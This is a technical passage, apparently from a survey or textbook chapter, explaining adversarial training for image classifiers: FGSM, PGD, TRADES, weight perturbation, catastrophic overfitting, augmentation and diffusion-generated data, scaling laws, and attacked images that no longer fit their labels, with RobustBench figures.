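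The radii in this study are so small that the improvements from classical augmentation do not amount to a defence. An ℓ∞ limit of 1/255 is an eighth of the usual one for CIFAR-10, yet the attacks still made even the best networks misclassify roughly half of the images or more. Mixed and generated images have worked better when the training data also contain adversarial examples, because these include the harmful changes that random sampling misses.

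## Adversarial training on worst-case perturbations

Adversarial training is a form of data augmentation that uses an attack on the current network to generate the altered copies. Before each weight update, the training program searches the perturbation set of every image in the batch for a version with a high loss, then trains on that version with the original label. It repeats the search because the harmful changes differ as the network learns. In their survey *Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) discuss this step alongside Cutout, CutMix and mixup as a way to make the training data more varied.

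Goodfellow and colleagues compared adversarial training with random noise in 2014. When they attacked MNIST digits by moving every pixel value by 0.25, an ordinarily trained network misclassified 89.4% of them. Training with random noise of up to 0.25 hardly changed the error rate, which was 86.2% when the noise moved each value up or down by the full amount and 90.4% when the size of each shift was also random. Training on a mixture of clean and attacked digits reduced the error rate to 17.9%. The researchers describe adversarial training as picking out the hard examples among the noisy ones. However, they tested with the same one-step attack they had used in training, and attacks with several steps later defeated networks trained this way.

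### The min-max objective and the one-step attack

Ordinary augmentation minimises the average loss over random changes to an image. Adversarial training replaces this average with a maximum. It looks for the weights that minimise the average, over all training images, of

max L(x′, y), taken over every x′ in B(x, ε).

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made this min-max objective the standard description of the method. The inner maximisation is an attack that holds the weights fixed and searches for the worst version of each image. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the images the attack finds. If the maximum loss for an image is small enough, no change within the perturbation set can make the network misclassify it, so the objective corresponds closely to worst-case robustness.

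The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, approximates the inner maximum in one step. It treats the loss as a straight-line function of the pixels. With g₁, …, gₙ for the slopes of the loss with respect to the n input values,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + … + gₙδₙ.

Under an ℓ∞ limit each δᵢ can vary independently, so the largest sum comes from raising every value with a positive slope by ε and lowering every value with a negative slope by ε:

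x′ = x + ε · sign(g).

Suppose an image has only three values, with slopes of 2, −0.5 and 0.1, and ε is 0.1. FGSM changes the values by +0.1, −0.1 and +0.1, for a predicted rise in the loss of 0.26. The program then clips the result to the valid brightness range. One backward pass through the network computes all the slopes, so the attack takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step. FGSM finds the exact worst case when there are two classes and the score is a weighted sum of the inputs. For a deep network, it relies on the straight-line approximation, which usually gets less accurate as ε grows.

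### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recomputes the slopes after each one. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) uses typical settings for CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 and ten steps of 2/255. For a training image x with label y, adversarial training with these settings works as follows:

1. Start from x plus a random change of at most 8/255 in each value.
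2. Compute the slopes of the loss with respect to the values of the current image.
3. Move each value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project the image back into the perturbation set, by clipping each value to within 8/255 of the original and to the range from 0 to 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been ten steps.
6. Update the weights on the final image, with the label y.

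Ten steps of 2/255 add up to 20/255, which is more than the 16/255 between a pixel's lowest and highest permitted values, so the search can cross the whole perturbation set and change direction on the way. For an ℓ2 limit, step 3 uses the slopes themselves instead of their signs, and step 4 shortens the total change if it exceeds the limit.

Step 6 treats the worst image as fixed, even though that image depends on the weights. Mądry and colleagues justify this with Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation. If δ* is a change that maximises the loss, then under the theorem's conditions the slope of the maximum loss with respect to the weights equals the slope of the ordinary loss at x + δ*. The program can therefore train on the attacked image as if it were any other. The theorem requires a smooth loss and an exact maximum. Neither condition usually holds for neural networks, but in Mądry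 and colleagues' experiments the loss on attacked images still fell steadily.

### What a PGD search can miss

The image x* on which PGD ends lies inside the perturbation set, so its loss cannot exceed the worst case:

L(x*, y) ≤ max L(x′, y).

PGD therefore gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, because its search may miss a worse image. Adversarial training minimises this lower bound, so a low value does not guarantee that the worst-case loss is also low. Certified training instead minimises a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss.

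To investigate how much PGD misses, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random points in the perturbation set around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The searches ended at many different images, often far apart, but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack using only the gradients of the loss would find images with much higher loss, though they accepted that isolated ones might exist.

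Their measured accuracy depended moderately on the strength of the search. An adversarially trained MNIST network, attacked at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, classified 93.2% of the digits correctly after 40 steps of PGD from one start, and 89.3% with 100 steps and 20 starts. Their CIFAR-10 network, trained against seven-step PGD, had an accuracy of 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps.

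RobustBench tests every entry with AutoAttack, using perturbations of up to 8/255. Mądry and colleagues' method has a clean accuracy of 87.14% and a robust accuracy of 44.04%, compared with 94.78% and 0.0% for a standard network. The method was a large advance in 2017, when most other defences soon failed under stronger attacks, but by April 2026 it ranked only 79th of the 99 entries.

Mądry and colleagues also found that robustness requires larger networks. A robust classifier has to separate not just the images in different classes but also all their allowed perturbations, which can require a much more complicated boundary between the classes. Some of their small networks could learn the ordinary task but, when trained against PGD, predicted the same class for every image.

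### TRADES

The min-max objective doesn't distinguish an image that the network gets wrong from the start from one that it gets wrong only after an attack. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, separate the two:

robust error = clean error + boundary error.

The boundary error is the share of images that the network classifies correctly but that have an adversarial example within the radius. If a network misclassifies 10% of unchanged images and an attacker can change its prediction on another 35%, its robust error is 45%. Zhang and colleagues' method, TRADES, has a loss term for each part. For each image it minimises

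L(x, y) + β · max KL[p(x), p(x′)], taken over every x′ in B(x, ε),

where p(x) is the network's list of class probabilities, KL is the measure of disagreement used in AugMix's consistency loss, and β is a weight that the developer chooses. The first term asks for the right answer on the clean image. The second penalises a changed prediction, whatever the label.

Suppose a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on the clean photograph and 0.6 on the attacked one, with "dog" getting the rest. The clean loss is then about 0.11 and the disagreement about 0.23. Multiplying the disagreement by β = 6, one of Zhang and colleagues' usual settings, gives a penalty of about 1.36, so training mostly pushes the two predictions to agree.

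TRADES finds x′ with PGD, but the search must not start at x itself. The predictions for x and x′ are identical there, so the disagreement is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore add very small Gaussian noise to x before the first step.

Running one attack for longer is a weak test of robustness. For a TRADES network with a clean accuracy of 84.92%, increasing PGD from 20 to 1,000 steps lowered robust accuracy only from 56.61% to 56.43%. AutoAttack, which combines different attacks, later lowered it to 53.08%.

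On RobustBench, TRADES leads Mądry and colleagues' entry by nine points, but most of this difference probably comes from other aspects of training. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* also reports results for plain PGD training on the same network architecture, using the weights from the best point in the run. This avoids robust overfitting, in which robustness on test images declines late in training. Plain PGD training reached 86.07% clean accuracy and 52.60% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 84.65% and 53.08% for TRADES.

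### Adversarial weight perturbation

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) extends the attack from the images to the network itself. The program looks for a small change v to the weights θ that raises the loss on the whole batch, and trains the network to do well in spite of it. The objective is to choose the weights θ that minimise

max over v of the average of max L(x′, y; θ + v),

where the inner maximum is over the perturbation set of each image and the average is over the batch. By default, each training step works as follows:

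1. Attack the images with ten steps of PGD.
2. Take one step in the weights in the direction that raises the average loss on these attacked images. The change to each layer is limited to a small fraction of that layer's size, for example 0.5%.
3. Compute the usual weight update at the changed weights θ + v.
4. Remove v and apply the update to the original weights θ.

A change to the weights affects all the images at once, unlike the separate changes that PGD finds for each image. Training against such weight changes favours a flat minimum of the loss on attacked images. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, measured flatness for many versions of adversarial training and found that it correlates with better robustness on new images. This correlation does not prove that flatness causes the better robustness, but AWP provides more direct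 evidence because it changes the flatness deliberately.

AWP raised the AutoAttack accuracy of plain PGD training from 52.60% to 54.04%, and that of TRADES from 53.08% to 56.17%. Clean accuracy fell by half a point with PGD training and rose by 0.7 points with TRADES. Training took about 8% longer. The gain was smaller for a network also trained on a large collection of unlabelled photographs, where robust accuracy rose from 59.53% to 60.05% and clean accuracy fell from 89.69% to 88.25%. Random changes to the weights did not work as a substitute, because small ones had almost no effect and ones large enough to flatten the minimum made the network hard to train.

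However, a flat minimum alone does not ensure high test robustness. In the same experiments, stopping plain adversarial training early gave the flattest minimum but not the highest test robustness, because the network was not yet very robust even on its training images.

### The cost of the search and catastrophic overfitting

A ten-step PGD search needs ten backward passes for each batch, and the weight update needs one more, so adversarial training takes roughly 11 times as much computation as standard training. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, quote a training time of 80 hours for Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network. An earlier shortcut, "free" adversarial training, took about ten hours. It used each backward pass both to change the images and to update the weights, and it repeated every batch several times so that the perturbations could build up.

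Wong and colleagues went back to FGSM but started it from a random point in the perturbation set. Training this way took six minutes to reach 45% robust accuracy under PGD. On ImageNet, at a radius of 2/255, it took 12 hours to reach 43%, compared with 50 hours for free training.

Much of this speed-up came from general techniques, such as a faster learning-rate schedule and lower-precision arithmetic, which also accelerate PGD training. When Wong and colleagues applied them to both methods, their best FGSM version took 12 minutes and reached 46.06% robust accuracy, while seven-step PGD took 69 minutes and reached 50.69%. One-step training was therefore about six times as fast, but its robust accuracy was more than four points lower.

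One-step training can also fail suddenly. Without the random start, Wong and colleagues' network finished with a clean accuracy of 85.18% and a robust accuracy of 0.00% under PGD, a failure they named catastrophic overfitting. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) tracked this failure during training in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*. Around the 23rd pass through the data, their network's accuracy dropped from 40.1% to 0.0% under PGD but jumped from 43.5% to 86.7% under FGSM, so monitoring only FGSM accuracy would have hidden the failure.

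FGSM works only if the gradient of the loss at the original image stays roughly the same across the perturbation set. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured this with gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the gradient at the original image and the gradient at a random nearby point. It equals 1 if the loss is linear and is close to 0 if the two gradients are unrelated. They found that alignment collapsed at the same time as robustness. After this collapse, FGSM no longer finds images that are hard for the network, so the network trains on easy ones and doesn't learn to resist the harmful perturbations elsewhere in the set.

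Researchers disagree about why a random start helps. Wong and colleagues suggested that it exposes the network to more varied changes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing PGD to change every value by exactly plus or minus ε. The network was as robust as one trained with normal PGD (50.64% against 50.48%), so variety was not essential. They argue instead that a random start makes the average change smaller, and that the straight-line approximation is more accurate for smaller changes. Consistent with this, FGSM with no random start and a step of 7/255 instead of 8/255 reached 45.35%, compared with 45.60% with a random start. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) likewise reports no collapse with a step of 4/255. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) proposes instead that a random start lets training recover after a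 collapse begins. In its experiments, FGSM without a random start also stayed robust when training switched to PGD for a few batches at each collapse.

A random start doesn't always prevent the collapse. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, it worked at radii up to 9/255 but left no robustness at 10/255. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that at a fixed radius it only delayed the collapse, from about the 20th pass to the 70th. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's method, GradAlign, adds a penalty for poorly aligned slopes and prevents the collapse at larger radii, but it brings little benefit at the usual 8/255. RobustBench lists it with 79.84% clean and 43.93% robust accuracy, against 83.34% and 43.21% for Wong and colleagues' method on the same type of network.

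### The trade-off between accuracy and robustness

Adversarially trained networks usually make more mistakes on unchanged images. This trade-off is easy to study in TRADES because a single number, β, controls the balance. Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with different values of β and tested them with 20 steps of PGD. With β = 0.1, clean accuracy was 91.31% and robust accuracy 26.53%. With β = 1 the figures were 87.01% and 44.68%, and with β = 5 they were 81.72% and 50.64%. The trade-off became less favourable as β rose. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 added 18 points of robust accuracy and lost four points of clean accuracy, while raising it from 1 to 5 added six and lost five. On MNIST, which is much easier, clean accuracy fell by only a quarter of a point across the whole range of β. Robey reports the same pattern on CIFAR-10 for another method with an adjustable balance,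 using both ResNet-18 and the larger ResNet-50.

Zhang and colleagues use a simple example to argue that the conflict can be inherent. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, divided into strips of width ε that belong alternately to two classes. A classifier that follows the strips makes no mistakes on unchanged inputs, but every input is within ε of the next strip, so an attacker always succeeds and the robust error is 100%. A classifier that gives the same answer everywhere is wrong half of the time, but no attack can make it worse, so its robust error is only 50%.

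This example proves less than it seems to, because the true class changes within the perturbation set, and the definition of local robustness assumes that it doesn't. People still see the same class in a photograph altered by 8/255, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust should be possible in principle.

An earlier example by Tsipras and colleagues avoids this objection. Suppose that one strong feature indicates the correct class 95% of the time, while many weak features are each very slightly correlated with it. Combining the weak features gives almost perfect accuracy, but an attacker can make them all favour the wrong class by shifting each one slightly. A robust classifier therefore has to ignore them and has an accuracy of only 95%. This conflict would remain even with unlimited data. Whether photographs contain many such weak features is an empirical question.

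The main reply to these arguments is that most of the loss of accuracy seen in practice comes from a shortage of data. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes robust self-training, which uses extra unlabelled images. A standard network is trained first and supplies labels for these images. A second network then trains on both sets of images with the TRADES penalty. This penalty suits unlabelled images because it compares two of the network's predictions and needs no human label.

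The RobustBench entries below support this reply. The figures are percentages for CIFAR-10, with attacks of size 8/255. The first number in each Wide ResNet's name is its depth and the second is its width.

| Training method | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Wide ResNet 28-10 | 94.78 | 0.0 |
| "Free" adversarial training | Wide ResNet 34-10 | 86.11 | 41.47 |
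| PGD (Mądry and colleagues) | Wide ResNet 34-10 | 87.14 | 44.04 |
| TRADES | Wide ResNet 34-10 | 84.92 | 53.08 |
| TRADES with AWP | Wide ResNet 34-10 | 85.36 | 56.17 |
| TRADES with unlabelled photographs | Wide ResNet 28-10 | 89.69 | 59.53 |
| Adversarial training with 1 million synthetic images | Wide ResNet 28-10 | 87.33 | 60.73 |
| Adversarial training with 20 million synthetic images | Wide ResNet 28-10 | 92.44 | 67.31 |

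Adding unlabelled photographs to TRADES improved both clean and robust accuracy by about five points or more, even with a smaller network. Among the networks of size 28-10, increasing the number of synthetic images from one million to 20 million narrowed the gap in clean accuracy to the standard network from 7.5 points to 2.3 and raised robust accuracy by more than six points. The 20-million-image entry also used a better image generator, so the number of images does not account for the whole difference. A much larger network trained with 300 million synthetic images leads the table, with 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy.

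The trade-off has therefore become smaller, but these figures don't show that it has disappeared, because the standard network in the table was not trained on the additional images, which might have improved its clean accuracy too. A developer with a fixed dataset and network still has to choose a balance between clean and robust accuracy. Extra data allow a better combination of the two, but each additional image requires its own PGD search in every pass.

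### Other norms and corruptions

Robustness under one norm guarantees only a little robustness under another. Any change with an ℓ2 length of at most 8/255 also moves each value by at most 8/255. A network that is robust to every change within the usual ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 is therefore also robust within an ℓ2 radius of 8/255, or about 0.031, which is a sixteenth of the customary 0.5. Conversely, robustness within an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 image guarantees robustness within an ℓ∞ radius of about 2.3/255. Robustness beyond these limits depends on what the particular network has learned.

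Mądry and colleagues tested their ℓ∞-trained networks with ℓ2 versions of PGD. The MNIST network kept fairly good accuracy up to an ℓ2 radius of 4.5, which is enough to turn 20 pixels from black to white. They note that changes of this size could confuse a person. This suggests that the attack had trouble finding harmful changes, more than that the network was robust. Accuracy under PGD is only an upper bound on accuracy under worst-case perturbations, and this experiment did not include other kinds of ℓ2 attack. Even within the ℓ∞ norm, the MNIST network's accuracy fell sharply soon after the attack exceeded the training radius.

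Adversarial training helps modestly against corruptions. On CIFAR-10-C, adversarially trained networks do better than a standard network but worse than networks trained with AugMix, which takes much less computation. Andriushchenko and Flammarion cite work in which adversarial training improved accuracy under some changes in the data and reduced it under others. Yin and colleagues found that, like Gaussian noise training, it improved accuracy on high-frequency corruptions such as noise and reduced it on low-frequency ones such as fog.

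A developer who needs protection against several kinds of change can include them all in the perturbation set. For example, the program can run one PGD search under an ℓ∞ limit and another under an ℓ2 limit, then train on whichever image has the higher loss. Tramèr and Boneh, and separately Maini and colleagues, extended adversarial training to several types of attack in 2019. Each additional type needs its own search, so using two types roughly doubles the computation needed to find the training images. The network also has to satisfy a stricter requirement with the same number of weights.

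## Mixed and generated images in adversarial training

If adversarial training goes on too long, accuracy on attacked test images can peak and then decline, even though the loss on attacked training images keeps falling. Rice and colleagues described this problem, called robust overfitting, in 2020. Li, Qiu and Spratling (2024) measured it in *AROID* on a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 against ten-step PGD. The network's accuracy under AutoAttack peaked at 52.3% and had fallen to 46.6% by the 200th pass through the data. Clean accuracy rose slightly over the same period, from 85.8% to 86.2%, so monitoring it would not have revealed the decline.

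The simplest remedy is to test the network against PGD after every pass and keep the weights from the best one. This avoids the decline but gives up whatever the network might have gained from longer training. Using a larger network doesn't solve the problem either. Li and colleagues tried two networks with over 40% more weights, and both networks still lost accuracy after their peaks, by 4.1 and 5.4 points.

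### CutMix with weight averaging

For several years, researchers found that the more elaborate augmentation methods, designed for standard training, often failed to improve adversarial robustness. This was disappointing because augmentation seems an obvious remedy for overfitting, which usually means that the training data are too few or too uniform.

Li and colleagues explain this by the difficulty of the training images. Harder images are harder to memorise, which reduces overfitting. But adversarial training is already demanding, and if augmentation makes it too hard for the network, accuracy and robustness both suffer. Both effects appear in their CIFAR-100 results. CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes the labels, raised robust accuracy at the end of training from 24.2% to 26.2% but lowered the highest robust accuracy reached during training from 28.0%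 to 27.5%.

Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) got better results by combining CutMix with weight averaging. In weight averaging, the program keeps a second copy of the weights, θ̄, and after each update moves it slightly towards the current weights θ:

θ̄ ← τθ̄ + (1 − τ)θ.

With τ = 0.995, the copy mostly reflects the last few hundred updates. The developer uses this copy as the final network. In Li and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, robust accuracy was 52.26% with flips and crops alone, 53.38% with CutMix, 54.29% with weight averaging and 56.03% with both. The combination gained 3.8 points, somewhat more than the sum of the separate gains.

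Another of their experiments suggests why the two methods complement each other. Weight averaging raised the network's peak to 57.3%, but without CutMix the network then lost 2.3 points by the end of a 400-pass run. Adding CutMix to the augmentations left the peak unchanged and reduced the decline to 0.2 points.

CutMix also makes PGD less reliable as a test of robustness. A network trained with CutMix kept 60.1% accuracy under a strong version of PGD but only 53.3% under AutoAttack, a gap of almost seven points. With flips and crops, the gap was about three points. Li and colleagues suspect that CutMix partly hides the gradients that PGD follows.

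### Learned augmentation policies

AROID, Li and colleagues' method, adjusts the difficulty of the augmentation for each image while the classifier trains. A second network, the policy network, takes an image and outputs probabilities for the options within each of four kinds of change: flipping, cropping, altering colour or shape, and erasing a patch. The program draws one option of each kind, applies them in order, and then attacks the result as usual.

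The policy network trains on a score for how useful the difficulty is. Write x̂ for the augmented image and x̂* for the same image after the attack. L is the loss of the classifier in training, and L₀ is the loss of a fixed classifier trained earlier without augmentation. The score is

[L(x̂*) − L(x̂)] − λ[L₀(x̂) − L₀(x)].

The first bracket is large when the augmented image is easy to attack. The second is large when the augmentation has made the image hard to recognise even without an attack, and the weight λ sets how heavily this counts against the augmentation. A further penalty keeps the probabilities from concentrating on a few operations. Without it, robust accuracy in a smaller network fell from 50.6% to 22.5%.

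On the Wide ResNet, AROID raised robust accuracy from 52.26% to 55.91% and clean accuracy from 85.83% to 88.99%, and it reduced the decline after the peak from 5.6 points to 0.9. AROID alone had about the same robust accuracy as CutMix with weight averaging. Adding weight averaging and adversarial weight perturbation to AROID raised robust accuracy to 57.03%. AROID increases computation by as much as 44%, but settings that increase it by about 10% lose little robustness.

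Learning the policy accounts for only part of the improvement. On a smaller network, choosing at random from AROID's list of operations raised robust accuracy from 48.2% to 49.2%, and the learned policy raised it to 50.6%. Random choice lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 points, while the learned policy raised it by 2.2 points.

### The Universal Adversarial Augmenter

All of these methods still run an attack on every training image. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Power of Many*, try to avoid this with the Universal Adversarial Augmenter (UAA). They first train a generator network to produce a harmful change to an image in a single forward pass, altering each value by at most 0.03. The generator trains by attacking a classifier with random weights. They replace this classifier at the start of each pass through the data so that the generator cannot specialise in one classifier. They then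 freeze the generator and use it as an ordinary augmentation.

UAA, combined with random erasing, AugMix and softened labels, reportedly raised a Wide ResNet's accuracy under PGD from 0.43% to 48.83%, with a clean accuracy of 92.29%. Training took about seven hours, compared with almost eleven for PGD training. Wang and colleagues report no AutoAttack results, and UAA does not appear in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table of April 2026. If accuracy were as high under AutoAttack as under PGD, this would be an excellent result for a method that runs no attack on the classifier during training.

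Wang and colleagues' version of PGD also appears to have been weak. PGD refines FGSM's single step over many steps, so it should cause more errors at the same radius. But on CIFAR-100, the UAA network kept 30.46% accuracy under PGD and only 19.5% under FGSM. On CIFAR-10, an undefended ResNet-18 kept 20.93% under PGD, whereas a standard network normally falls to about zero. A network trained against PGD kept 68.00%, compared with 55.5% for the same design in Li and colleagues' tests. Wang and colleagues do not state the radius of their test attacks, and they report PGD accuracies of both 48.83% and 51.17% for what appears to be the same combination of methods. Their robustness claim therefore remains unconfirmed.

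Their experiments on softened labels are still a useful warning against relying on one-step attacks. A softened label gives the correct class a probability slightly below 1 and shares the remainder among the other classes. This change alone raised the accuracy of a network trained with RandAugment from 6.37% to 43.48% under FGSM, a one-step attack, but much of that gain disappeared under PGD, a stronger attack, where accuracy was only 22.11%. Mixup and CutMix also use softened labels, so in a one-step test, a gain that comes from the labels can be mistaken for an effect of mixing images.

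### Training on images from a diffusion model

Generated images have improved adversarial training much more than any augmentation policy. They come from a diffusion model, a network that has learned to remove noise from pictures. The usual procedure is:

1. Train the diffusion model on the original training images only. The program adds noise of varying strength to each image, and the model learns to recover the original, with the class as an extra input.
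2. Choose a class, start from pure noise, and let the model remove the noise in a series of steps, for example 20. The chosen class becomes the label of the new image.
3. Repeat step 2 until there are millions of labelled images.
4. Fill each training batch with a mixture of original and generated images, for example one original for every seven generated ones.
5. Attack every image in the batch with PGD and update the classifier, usually with the TRADES loss and weight averaging.

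If the diffusion model doesn't take a class as input, an ordinary classifier can label its images afterwards, as in robust self-training.

The table shows how much this has raised accuracy for one large network design, Wide ResNet 70-16. The figures are percentages from RobustBench, for ℓ∞ attacks of 8/255.

| Generated images | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, robust |
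|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.29 | 57.14 | 60.86 | 30.03 |
| 1 million (Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) | 88.54 | 64.20 | 63.56 | 34.64 |
| 100 million (Gowal and colleagues, 2021) | 88.74 | 66.10 | not listed | not listed |
| 50 million (*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, 2023) | 93.25 | 70.69 | 75.22 | 42.66 |

The 2023 entry used half as many generated images as Gowal and colleagues, but its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 4.6 percentage points higher. Its newer diffusion model produced better images, although the training recipes also differed in other ways.

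CIFAR-100 remains much harder than CIFAR-10. It has as many training images but ten times as many classes, so each class has only 500 photographs. The 2023 network still leads an April 2026 copy of RobustBench's CIFAR-100 table. Under attack, it still correctly classifies 57% of the images it gets right when they are clean, compared with 76% on CIFAR-10.

Generated images can help even when the model that produces them was trained on the same 50,000 photographs as the classifier, partly because they prevent robust overfitting. The classifier rarely sees the same image twice. Consistent with this, Li and colleagues found that AROID added only 0.17 points when they trained with 50 million generated images, compared with 3.65 points without them.

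Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained the network that still led RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table in April 2026, with a robust accuracy of 73.71%. They used 300 million different images from three generators and trained on some of them twice, for about 500 million examples in all. Another group added an operation that filters the finished network's internal values, which raised its AutoAttack accuracy to 75.28%. An attack adapted to this operation reduced the accuracy to 73.10%, below the original network's.

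*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) also uses the diffusion model's internal features. It adds a loss term that trains the classifier to produce features for an attacked image that resemble the diffusion model's features for the original image with a little noise. With a vision transformer and 50 million generated images, this raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 71.31% to 72.03%, just below the record. The gains were larger for a smaller network trained without generated images, where robust accuracy rose from 55.27% to 57.71% and clean accuracy from 84.62% to 89.18%.

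Huang and colleagues also tested generated data on ImageNet, at the usual radius of 4/255. Adding four million generated images raised the robust accuracy of a pretrained convolutional network from 49.40% to 54.34%, and their extra loss term raised it further to 56.42%. More generated images may not always help at this resolution. Li and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Azizi and colleagues in which adding more than about 1.2 million generated ImageNet images made classifiers worse at 256 × 256 pixels and above. That study used other generators and did not involve adversarial training, so it does not contradict Huang and colleagues' result.

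### A scaling law for adversarial training

Bartoldson and colleagues studied how much this approach could improve with more data and computation. They trained Wide ResNets of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million generated images from seven sources of different quality. They then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts the test loss from the scale of the training.

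They measured image quality by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares statistics of generated and real images. Lower is better, and zero would mean that the statistics match exactly. Their generators ranged from 35.54 to 1.65. If N is the number of weights, D the number of training images and F the FID, the main version of the law is

loss = A/N^α + B′/D^β + E′

B′ = B(1 + F)^ζ

E′ = E(1 + F)^η.

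The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the dataset grows. E′ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and dataset. The fitted values were A = 6.69, B = 9.89, E = 0.48, α = 0.24, β = 0.23, ζ = −0.28 and η = 0.16. Poorer images raise E′ because η is positive. The negative ζ makes the second term smaller for poorer images, so adding more of them reduces the loss less.

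For a network with 300 million weights and 100 million images from the best generator, the three terms are about 0.06, 0.11 and 0.56, for a total loss of 0.73. The last term, the floor, makes up three quarters of the loss, and more data from that generator cannot reduce it.

To turn losses into accuracies, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a straight line to their results:

robust accuracy ≈ 1.26 − 0.75 × loss.

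The example network's accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack comes out at about 71%. With unlimited scale, the predicted accuracy under the same attack is about 84% for the best generator and about 90% for perfect images. Accuracy under this attack is usually about one percentage point higher than under AutoAttack.

The law works well within the range of the experiments. It predicted the loss for two generators that Bartoldson and colleagues had left out of the fit, and it implied that the 2023 record network was too large for its amount of training data. They therefore trained a network with 79 million weights instead of 267 million, using more images but the same total computation. It reached 71.59%, almost a point more than the larger network.

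The plateau is much less certain because it lies far beyond anything anyone has trained. A second formula, fitted to all seven sources, has a floor of 0.52 for perfect images. On the same straight line, that floor corresponds to about 87%, so the choice of formula alone moves the plateau by three points. The plateau also applies only to this kind of network and training, and a better method could have a lower floor.

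Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, even with unlimited perfect data. That is about 3,000 years of work for 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024, and hundreds of millions of times the computation behind their record network. The exact figure is unreliable because the curve is almost flat near the plateau. According to the fitted exponents, halving the remaining distance to the floor takes over 300 times as much computation, so a small error in the floor changes the estimate by orders of magnitude. The same exponents still support the conclusion that scale alone is not a feasible way to close the gap.

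### Attacked images that no longer fit their labels

A floor above zero could mean that the training method is limited or that some test images have no right answer. To investigate, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images that their record network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team labelled the attacked versions and then the clean ones, marking each answer as high or low confidence. GPT-4, an OpenAI model that accepts images, also labelled the attacked versions.

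The three people labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly on average. The claim that people fail on roughly 10% of attacked images assumes that they would also have been right on all 7,371 images that the network got right under attack, which would make their average accuracy over the whole test set 90.46%.

Bartoldson and colleagues counted fewer images as invalid (no longer showing the labelled class). They accepted an image as valid if two of the four participants labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. This left 727 invalid images, 7.3% of the test set. In 39% of these, most participants gave the same wrong answer as the network. For example, an attacked horse could look convincingly like a dog. The rest were too unclear to recognise.

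Local robustness assumes that the true class does not change within the perturbation set, and these images violate that assumption. If the set around a photograph of a horse includes a picture that people take for a dog, a locally robust network must classify that picture as a horse. Perfect robust accuracy at 8/255 would then require disagreeing with people, and a proof of robustness at this radius would certify that mistake. Bartoldson and colleagues found that ten-step PGD can also produce pictures that no longer fit their labels, so training can suffer as well.

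One clear example shows that the assumption can fail, but this study cannot reliably estimate how often it does. The three participants were colleagues who knew CIFAR-10 and the purpose of the research, so they were not a representative sample, and nobody checked the assumption for the other 7,371 images. The participants also mislabelled more than a tenth of the clean versions, so the attack did not cause all of their errors on the attacked ones. CIFAR-10 images are so small that some are hard to recognise even when clean.

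The count could also be too low. It includes only the pictures that AutoAttack found against one network, and the perturbation sets around other test images may contain invalid pictures that the attack missed. Bartoldson and colleagues cite work by Gaziv and colleagues (2023) in which attacks on robust networks fooled people more readily than attacks on ordinary ones. Attacks on a strong network may therefore produce many invalid pictures from a test set where attacks on a weak network produce almost none.

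The predicted plateau and the human average are both about 90%, which suggests a connection, but both figures are uncertain and the match may be partly a coincidence. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) attributes the plateau only partly to invalid images.

Invalid images account for only 28% of the record network's errors under attack, and people could still recognise the rest. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, but it also raises the human average to 96.46%, which leaves a gap of 17 points. The 79.49% overstates the network's robustness, because all 727 excluded images were ones it had got wrong. Bartoldson and colleagues propose attacks that produce only images that still fit their labels. Until such attacks exist, a score at 8/255 remains useful for comparing networks, but 100% is the wrong goal because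 some attacked images no longer fit their labels.

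## Input cleaning, gradient penalties and defences that failed under stronger tests

Training on adversarial examples takes a lot of computation and protects mainly against the kinds of change included in training. Many researchers have therefore looked for defences that need no extra examples. Some clean each image before it reaches the network. Others change the training loss so that the network responds less to small changes, and others refuse to classify images that look suspicious. Most of these defences had high robust accuracy in their designers' own tests but lost much of it when other people attacked them more carefully.

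### Compression, quantisation and random resizing

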